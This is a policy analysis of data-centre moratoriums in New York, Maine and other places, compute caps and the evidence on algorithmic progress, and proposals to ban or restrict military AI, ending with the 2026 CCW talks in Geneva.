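The legislature had already passed a stricter moratorium, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. The votes on 4 June were 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would stop permits for sites above 20 MW for one year and add lasting rules, some of them for sites as small as 1 MW. Large data centres would have to buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, according to Burns (2026), in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*. Owners would have to pay for programmes in the host community and meet labour standards. Unlike the order, the bill would exempt projects already under construction.

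Hochul's office called the bill complex and said it needed more work. It was still awaiting her decision on 2 September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*), and no signature or veto seems to have been announced since. She may still ask for amendments and sign it before the end of the year, as she did with the RAISE Act in 2025.

Hochul or a successor could withdraw the executive order at any time, and it places few permanent duties on data-centre owners. It does direct agencies to consider making owners pay towards grid upgrades, clean energy and an insurance pool. It also calls for an optional guide to help towns negotiate with developers over jobs and local investment.

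### Maine's veto and the local bans

Maine almost became the first state to pause data-centre building. In April 2026 its legislature approved a pause on new sites above 20 MW until November 2027, while a council studied their effects on the grid, electricity prices and the environment. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because legislators would not exempt a data centre planned for Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that she would otherwise have signed it.

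The legislature failed to override the veto. Maine still ended its tax incentives for data centres and set up an advisory council, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Developers can therefore build there, but without the tax incentives.

Cities and counties have gone much further than states in pausing data-centre construction. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counted at least 100 localities that had approved a pause by late July, while at least 15 states had considered one. In most states, at least one city or county had moved to pause construction by August (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

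Most of these pauses are short. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* recommends pauses of at least 180 days, the period Coweta County, Georgia, chose, and also praises a six-month pause in Prince George's County, Maryland. Some pauses have led to permanent rules. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and then banned those above 12,500 square feet (about 1,160 square metres). That limit allows a small server building but no site near the size of those used for frontier AI.

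### The November votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose restriction in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 MW, and Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centres. All seven measures in Illinois went against data centres.

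Some of the Illinois ballot questions and one in New Jersey were advisory, so local officials may ignore the results. One Wisconsin community will now require voters to approve any development that costs more than $450 million, which could include a car factory as well as a data centre. If that cost includes chips, $450 million would buy only about 12 MW of data centre at Epoch AI's price per megawatt, so the rule could be stricter than the 25 MW bans in Ohio.

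A near-unanimous result overstates national opposition to data centres, because measures like these tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting a project. Polls give a better idea of wider opinion. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Ohio has more than 200 of them, so many respondents probably knew something about living near one.

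### Bills, water and noise, or AI itself?

Ballots do not record why people voted as they did, and reporters have explained the votes differently. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned about for years. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use, local control and the rapid expansion of AI.

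The wording of the measures supports the local explanation. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) sorts them into bans and megawatt caps, votes on zoning, votes on agreements with developers, requirements for voter approval, and advisory questions. All of these concern whether to allow a building, whatever its computers do. But a town has no power to regulate AI models, and a resident who fears AI may have no other chance to vote on it, so the wording does not show how many people used a vote about a building to object to the technology.

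Polls suggest such people are a minority. Brookings reports that the most common worries are the environment, costs, and big technology companies building near people's homes. Some people also fear that AI will take jobs or that the companies have too much power, and a data centre is the one part of the AI industry they can see and obstruct.

Hochul's own reasons for the moratorium were local. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) quotes her on utility bills, water supplies and noise. Hochul has promoted the use of AI in state government, and her order exempted the state's own AI consortium, which it probably would not have done if it were aimed at AI itself.

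The motive for a pause affects what would end it. In August Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia proposed a statewide moratorium that would lift for any project that did not raise water or electricity bills, pollute, or depend on secret agreements and special favours. A rich developer could meet most of those conditions by spending more. The Sanders bill would also require Congress to pass laws on AI products and jobs, so a developer could not end that pause by paying its own costs. Supporters of the two proposals can oppose the same data centre, but many of Warnock's would have reason to drop their opposition once the company agreed to pay.

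### The push for a national moratorium

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the same elections. Edwards cites a Newsweek analysis in which the strongest supporters of faster data-centre building were the most likely to lose their seats. The analysis may exaggerate the issue's effect, since Republicans in general did badly that year. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers", although Husted had sponsored the Senate version of the Ratepayer Protection Act.

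On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called on Congress to pass the moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced. Speakers included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor, and Chellie Pingree, who is in line to chair a spending subcommittee. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes Pingree on energy costs, the grid, and air and water, and McGovern accusing the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI". Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House committee responsible for energy, had called for a national moratorium earlier in the year.

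Republican Senator Josh Hawley had made a similar call the week before, urging his party to act, including by pausing data centres, before it lost its Senate majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) finds few Republicans who would clearly follow him. Roger Marshall of Kansas supports local moratoriums. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who wrote the GRID Act with Hawley, has not publicly backed a complete halt. The economist Matt Hasan, quoted in the article, warns against confusing a coalition that wants accountability with one that is ready to stop construction nationally.

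By early December, neither chamber appeared to have voted on a moratorium. The new majorities take office in January, but Trump will still be president. He called New York's pause a "terrible decision" that would send jobs and tax revenue elsewhere (King, 2026, *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*). If he vetoed a national moratorium, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

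Rules on costs have a better chance of passing than a moratorium. Trump said he would have signed the Ratepayer Protection Act, and many Democrats opposed it because they thought it was too weak. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects Democrats to push for more federal mandates and is unsure how far another moratorium bill would get. The Democratic governors of Virginia and New Jersey have chosen stricter conditions for data centres instead of a statewide halt.

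### What earlier pauses abroad led to

The American pauses are too recent to show where projects go or what happens when building resumes. Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands restricted data centres several years earlier, mainly because of pressure on land and electricity.

Singapore stopped making state land available for new data centres in 2019. Existing data centres were using about 7% of the island's electricity. The government announced the end of the pause in January 2022 and replaced it with a competition for a small amount of capacity. In 2023 it chose four proposals, which shared about 80 MW and had to meet demanding energy-efficiency standards. A plan published in 2024 offered at least another 300 MW. Companies can build in Singapore again, but the state decides how much they build and picks those that offer it the most.

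After Singapore paused data-centre building, many projects went across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia. Johor's data-centre capacity rose from about 10 MW in 2021 to more than 1 GW by 2024, including projects that were only planned or begun. Singapore's pause cannot explain all of this growth, because Johor also had cheap land and power, and demand for AI was growing everywhere. But Johor is close enough to serve many of the same customers. By 2024 Johor had a committee to vet data centres and was turning some away over their use of power and water.

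Ireland restricted new grid connections for data centres around Dublin without passing a formal ban. In 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether a data centre was in an area short of power, and whether it could generate its own electricity or cut its use when asked. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then indicated that it would offer no new connections in the Dublin area until about 2028. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office, because companies kept filling sites that already had contracts. A pause that leaves existing permissions in place can take years to affect total use.

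Some Irish developers looked to gas-fired generators on their own sites, as American developers may do under the GRID Act. Others met refusals. In 2024, for example, the local council rejected Google's plan for another building in Dublin, partly because the grid lacked capacity. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the restrictions with a national policy. New large data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand and, after a transition period, cover at least 80% of their yearly use with additional Irish renewable power.

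Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped new data centres for a year in 2019, then allowed them in selected areas under limits on power. In 2022 the Dutch government halted approvals for data centres that covered more than 10 hectares and needed at least 70 MW, in response to a dispute over Meta's plan for a huge data centre on farmland at Zeewolde. Meta abandoned the plan that year. The government then barred such sites from almost the whole country, but made exceptions for Eemshaven and Middenmeer in the north, where large data centres already stood. Meta had announced a large site in Spain shortly before it suspended the Zeewolde plan, but that does not prove that the Spanish site replaced the Dutch one.

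| Place | What stopped | What ended or replaced it | Where projects went |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Some state permits for sites of 50 MW or more, from July 2026 | Still in force; a state study is under way | Too early to know |
| Groton, Connecticut | Sites above 5,000 square feet, for a year | A ban above 12,500 square feet | Unknown |
| Singapore | New data centres on state land, 2019–2022 | Competitions for limited capacity, with efficiency standards | Many to Johor, Malaysia |
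| Dublin | Most new grid connections, from 2021 | National rules on generation, storage and renewables | Existing sites kept growing; some developers turned to gas |
| Netherlands | Very large sites, 2022 | A lasting ban outside two northern locations | Meta dropped Zeewolde; two locations stayed open |

The authorities in all three countries eventually allowed some new building on stricter terms. None of these countries aimed to slow AI, and their experience provides little evidence about whether a pause could do so.

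### Are pauses a substitute for oversight?

Brookings argues that a moratorium achieves little unless officials use the time. Companies keep data about their construction and operations private, so researchers' estimates of the effects vary greatly and residents have to guess. Brookings wants more disclosure from companies, binding agreements on what a host community will receive, and enforceable protection for household bills. It expects local pauses to calm residents for a while without slowing the national boom, and warns that broad, permanent bans could damage the digital economy.

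Singapore offers some support for this view, since the lasting change came from the standards that followed the pause. It also suggests that a pause might help by letting a government demand more from companies that want to build. If construction continues while the government writes its rules, the largest sites may be finished before the rules are. NYPIRG, a New York campaign group, made a related argument for the legislature's bill, saying that the costs, water use and pollution deserved further study before building continued.

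The two sides therefore agree on much of what should happen during a pause, but not on what should happen if the new rules never arrive. The Sanders bill would keep construction frozen, while Brookings would let it continue under whatever safeguards existed. Some left-wing critics agree with Brookings on this point. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centres a tempting shortcut that would not give the public democratic control over how AI develops.

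Business groups object to the economic cost, Hughes and Chayes reported the day after the order in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* (2026). R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* (2026) predicts lost investment, fewer jobs, lower tax revenue and a setback for the country. The industry and its allies also argue that delay helps China. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls a construction ban a "policy sledgehammer" that would leave the underlying questions about resources unanswered.

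The local part of this argument is convincing for a town like Jay, which has lost its main employer and has few other offers. It is weaker where a state has paid heavily to attract the project. The Regulatory Review cites researchers who argue that tax incentives for data centres cost states more than the centres bring in, and officials who doubt that the promised jobs will materialise. The national part depends on whether projects move to other states. If a company builds in Ohio instead of New York, New York loses the investment, but the main loss to the United States is the delay.

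Supporters of moratoriums accept that projects move, and conclude that pauses should cover larger areas. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* concedes that a city's pause may push a project into a neighbouring area with weaker protections, where it can still raise bills for everyone served by the same utility. The institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, and argues that only the federal government can stop developers from playing one place off against another. Johor's experience suggests that projects can also move between countries, which the export ban in the Sanders bill is meant to prevent.

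## Would limits on computing slow dangerous AI?

A limit on chips, investment or electricity delays dangerous AI only if developers cannot make up for the missing compute with better methods. So far, developers have had more compute and better methods every year, so it is hard to tell how much the improvement in methods depends on the added compute.

### How much progress came from compute

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives them software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it succeeds at in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute that developers used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a model of why the two rose together.

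In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers raise that efficiency by running experiments, which also take compute. It follows that

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. OpenAI's forecasts imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and that reaching 80% reliability will be delayed by seven years.

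Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms, and their time horizons rose fairly predictably with training compute. This is decent evidence that compute matters when algorithms stay the same. But the test doesn't cover the assumption that matters more for a cap, that only compute limits the discovery of better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues call that assumption contestable, and it rules out from the start any runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips.

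Other estimates attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports a forecaster's estimate that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency 6.3-fold. By that estimate, software accounts for about 55% of progress.

### How fast the need for compute falls

Researchers usually measure efficiency by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to match an earlier model, and their estimates vary enormously. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reconstruct roughly a twofold gain each year from 2012 to 2023. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold. Direct comparisons between models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) give a median of about tenfold, but individual cases range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper describes the method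 as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the gain might be as high as 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and settles on about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

Part of the gain comes from better data, including text written by other models. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the large model's ability with little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. The usual measures count only the small model's compute. Training on another model's answers helps developers catch up with the frontier but does little to advance it. The highest estimates are therefore better evidence of how soon a follower could match today's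 models under a cap than of how soon anyone could surpass them.

The price of using AI is also falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a score is first reached, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

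That is the cost of running a model, not the compute needed to train one. Its fall also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in price at five- to tenfold a year and attributes about threefold to algorithms. However, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models work through far more text before they answer.

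### Which inventions would a cap have stopped?

Developers need compute to find better algorithms, so a cap on compute might slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise undermine it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, tested this idea on past innovations. He started with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail, and listed 36 innovations used in the main training of these models or their predecessors. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in all the reported experiments, and estimated the speed of the hardware.

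Many of the 36 innovations took little computation to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them in about 28 hours. Nine of the innovations took almost no computation because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result, although some of those nine needed a large cluster for a short test.

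About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100s, half the number that Scher and colleagues would let anyone own without declaring them. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If anything, he thinks his method overstates their effect, because researchers short of compute would drop weak ideas sooner, run their hardware for longer and look for improvements that suit small machines.

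Caps on compute could have more effect in the future. The compute used to develop new innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, by 2028 the typical innovation, excluding those that need almost no compute, would take 10²⁴ FLOP and a cluster of about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, and they would still be well below what frontier developers used for training in 2025.

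The study has serious gaps, most of which Barnett lists himself. He could not count failed experiments or the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He left out follow-up tests at larger scale and everything developers do after the main training, including the training that teaches models to reason step by step. The biggest problem for judging a cap is that he counts every innovation equally. A cap that blocked half of them might have prevented very little of the field's progress or nearly all of it, depending on which half.

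### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

Gundlach and colleagues found that some innovations saved much more compute than others. They removed innovations one at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations saved less than half of the compute.

The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Compared with the older design it replaced, it needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold reduction. They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more as compute grows.

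This makes Barnett's result seem less discouraging for caps. A researcher with eight chips could still have invented the Transformer, but would have gained much less from it and might not have noticed how good it was. However, the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from them to a scale more than 10,000 times larger.

Their finding also matters much more for a low cap than for a freeze at today's level, since a developer that keeps a frontier cluster keeps the benefits of its scale. Tom Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* If a company tripled its training compute in a year and measured a threefold gain in efficiency, the gain might have been only 2.5-fold with constant compute. He expects only a small slowdown, but says no one can check this unless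 companies publish their measurements.

AI systems might also take over the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether they could keep accelerating progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI would have to take on more of the research tasks quickly enough that the tasks left to people didn't hold up progress. Algorithms would also have to improve quickly enough for each chip to do more research, or the same chips would just be spread over more tasks. On a scale where anything above 1 is fast enough, Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the first condition and 1.07 for the second. Both estimates are very uncertain, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The model counts the compute that runs the AI researchers but not the compute they would need for experiments and training. A freeze would limit both,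 so the chance under a freeze may well be lower.

### Ability gained after training

A cap on training does not limit how people use a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one imposed any duties on inference. Yet users can get better results from a model by letting it reason for longer, having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer, or giving it tools and a memory. Ansari suggests that if a task requires a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP to solve in one attempt, a model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP might solve it given many attempts. Epoch AI's review estimates that, on some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute.

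The extra attempts also take compute, so a limit on chips or electricity, unlike a training cap, restrains this kind of progress. With a fixed number of chips, longer reasoning means fewer answers. But hardware limits can miss some of the growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips, and a limit in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents doesn't count either.

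Regulators could monitor inference directly. Ansari examines 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it, 15 of which build on technology commercial providers already use. None is adequate against a government that runs its own models. They also depend on a company running the model for its users, but people can run some models on their own computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

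### Why a fixed cap ages

How quickly a fixed cap becomes less restrictive depends on which of these estimates is right. Suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP took effect now. The table shows how long it would take, under each estimate, for a run of that size to match what 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP matches today's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years |
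| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years |

These times are probably too short, because the rates come from a period when there was no cap. But the first and last rows are both within Epoch AI's range, so a government could not know in advance how long its cap would last.

Regulators could keep lowering the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that an expert panel do this regularly, and notes that the European Commission can already update the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. The panel would run a broad set of tests on new models and lower the cap whenever a model reached an existing level of performance with less compute. Tests can miss dangerous abilities, so the panel would need a wide safety margin. Each reduction would also bring more people under the rules, and eventually ordinary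 university groups would need inspectors.

Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, so a limit on each site does not limit the run. Barnett warns that progress in distributed training could seriously weaken compute limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose countermeasures for caps in general that would help here: registering chips, checking their location, limiting in hardware which chips may work together, and having chip sellers and cloud companies identify their customers. A chip register alone would not reveal that two distant clusters were working on the same model, but customer records might if one company rented both.

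### If only the United States stops

The United States has a large lead in hardware. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. If the American stock stopped growing and China's grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's did recently, China would catch up in about two years.

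China would struggle to grow that fast. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and Huawei's Horinger site, which uses Chinese chips, is tiny compared with Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. Smuggling makes up for some of the shortage. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia. Scher and colleagues' figures imply a price of about $31,000 per H100, so $3 billion would buy about 96,000 of them. That would make a big cluster, but one with less than a tenth of the compute at Abilene.

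The lead in models is much shorter, closer to months than years. DeepSeek appeared to match OpenAI's o1 within months, using less training compute. In an Epoch AI test published in November 2026, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Followers stay close partly because they can copy published methods and train on the leaders' outputs. An American pause might therefore slow Chinese developers a little too, because they would have less to copy.

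American companies could also build abroad, as some did when Singapore paused construction. Even the fastest developers need well over a year to build a large data center on empty land, so a short freeze might end before much work had moved. A long freeze would give companies a strong reason to move, unless Washington also blocked exports of the chips, as the Sanders bill would.

### Prohibit superintelligence instead?

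ControlAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, opposes a ban on building datacenters, although it shares the fears of many people who want one. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, sets out the group's case and calls for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outwit and outcompete humanity.

They argue that a ban on American data centres would leave companies free to pursue superintelligence with better algorithms on their existing sites, or to build elsewhere, and that China could carry on regardless. They also distinguish superintelligence from "precursors" such as compute and current AI models. In their view, a country loses nothing by giving up superintelligence, because nobody could control it, but giving up compute would weaken the country's science, economy and military. They therefore call a one-sided building ban "unilateral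 disarmament". They propose an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, with mutual inspections, and sanctions or export controls for countries that break it.

Leahy and Alfour's evidence on algorithms is weaker than it sounds. They cite an estimate that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and that an equivalent model now costs $73. That nearly 600-fold fall took about seven years, which is 2.5-fold a year, and some of it came from cheaper hardware. Their alternative also depends on monitoring compute, because inspectors can't check a country for superintelligence directly and would have to look for large clusters and training runs. Leahy and Alfour already want governments to regulate and monitor precursors. Their real disagreement with supporters of a freeze is over whether the United States should act before other countries agree to do the same.

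The best argument for acting first is that stockpiled chips make a later agreement more fragile. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a company going at full speed devotes half its compute to improving its models. If it holds back for a year while its stock of chips keeps growing, it can then follow the same path with an eighth of its compute. Secret research becomes easier to hide when it uses a small part of a bigger data centre. A freeze on building would stop this and give engineers time to develop better ways to verify a treaty, which Ansari expects to take years.

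It is harder to say whether restraint by one country leads others to agree. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and an international ban opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built up a huge biological weapons programme. The case supports the view that going first can produce a treaty, but it also supports ControlAI's insistence on inspections, which that treaty lacked.

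### A two-year freeze, worked through

Suppose every country stopped building data centres and upgrading chips for two years, while existing sites kept running. Assume that the compute in the largest training runs would stay constant under this freeze but grow fourfold a year without it, and that algorithms would become three times as efficient each year in either case.

Without the freeze, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, for a combined gain of 12-fold a year, or 144-fold over two years. With the freeze, only algorithms improve, and the two-year gain is ninefold, which developers would otherwise have reached in about 11 months. The freeze therefore delays progress by about 13 months. Other assumptions about algorithms give very different results.

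| Yearly gain in efficiency without the freeze | Yearly gain during the freeze | Delay from a two-year freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 13 months |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 9 months |
| 100-fold, with AI doing the research | 100-fold | 6 months |
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 19 months |
| 3-fold | None | 24 months |

The last row is close to what Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, since in that model algorithmic progress eventually stalls when growth in compute stalls. The third row is closer to the runaway progress that Tadepalli considers.

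The delay depends mainly on how much algorithms improve once compute stops growing. If training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the delay in the first row rises by only a month. How developers use their existing chips matters more. If they served fewer customers to make their training runs four times as large, the 13-month delay would shrink to seven months.

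A different kind of model gives a similar result. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the transition from AI that has automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. In its model, compute doubles every six months, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, and research speeds up tenfold during the transition as AI improves. If compute keeps growing at this rate, the transition takes about 18 months. If compute stayed constant for the first two years and then grew as before, the same equations would give about 30 months, a delay of 12 months.

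The delay would last only if construction resumed at its old pace after the freeze. Chip factories could stay open in the meantime, and companies could spend two years stockpiling chips and preparing sites. They could then recover some of the lost time by filling those sites quickly. If only the United States stopped building, a delay of around a year would be longer than its lead in AI models, so the first dangerous system might come from a country that had not stopped.

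## Can military uses of AI be banned or licensed?

Limits on compute or data centres would hardly affect most AI weapons, because software that recognises targets needs little computing power. Governments that want to restrict military AI therefore need rules about what armed forces may do with it.

### What a ban would forbid

An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, whereas target-recommendation software suggests targets and a person decides whether to attack. The US military says that humans made the final decisions when it used AI in the conflict with Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But a person may approve a target after little review. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom a system named Lavender marked as a target. The Israeli military disputed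 the report. A ban limited to autonomous weapons would permit attacks approved this quickly, since a person still makes the decision.

Armed forces can also use AI in nuclear command, where it might analyse warnings of an attack, advise leaders or even launch a weapon. In cyber operations, AI can find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's networks without any physical weapon. Much of the remaining military use is logistics and analysis, such as planning fuel deliveries. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* calls logistics a lower-risk, higher-reward use and supports testing it in military exercises.

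The AI Now Institute's rule against all military applications would cover all these uses. Nobody would have to argue about how much control a person had over a weapon, but armed forces would lose software that finds buried mines or reads X-rays in an army hospital.

The table compares this rule with three narrower ones: a treaty proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, and the weapons limit that the AI company Anthropic put in its military contract.

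| Use | AI Now Institute | ICRC treaty proposal | US Defense Department policy | Anthropic's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Ban | Ban some, restrict the rest | Approval by senior officials, with exceptions | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| Target recommendation | Ban | Not covered | No special approval if an operator selects the target | Not covered |
| Nuclear launch | Ban | No separate rule | Separate US law on human control | No separate rule |
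| Cyber operations | Ban | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Logistics and analysis | Ban | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### A treaty in two parts

Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war, proposed detailed rules of this kind in 2021. The rules would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and all those that target people. Armed forces could use other autonomous weapons only against objects such as tanks and missiles, for a limited time and in a limited area, usually away from civilians. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

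Some governments prefer a much narrower first part, which would ban only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, so this version would add little. The ICRC's version would forbid using a machine to select soldiers as targets, even if the machine never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

Campaigners often say that a person must keep "meaningful human control", but campaigners and governments disagree about what that requires. Suppose an operator sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for half an hour and destroy any tank it recognises. The operator chooses the place, the time and the kind of target, but does not approve each attack. Some people would call this meaningful control, while others would require a decision about each tank.

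The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets the amount of human involvement vary with the weapon and the situation. This flexibility makes sense for a ship defending itself against missiles, but it makes a violation hard to prove.

China has said it would support a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper, it defined these as weapons that are lethal, work without any human control, cannot be stopped, attack indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so a ban using this definition would leave nearly every useful autonomous weapon legal. Russia argues that existing law is enough.

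The UN General Assembly has repeatedly voted for more work on the subject, although its resolutions do not bind governments. The first resolution passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with Russia voting against it and China abstaining. A second passed a year later by 166 to 3. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another by 156 to 5, but this time the United States joined Russia in voting against it.

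### How the Geneva talks ended

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before armies had adopted them. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

Its review conference in November 2026 opened with strong support for new law. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports the campaign's count from halfway through the week. One proposal called for governments to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish negotiations within a year.

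*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which usually mark text that has not been agreed. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters then gave up on a protocol and settled for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts.

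At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without specifying its contents or whether it would be legally binding.

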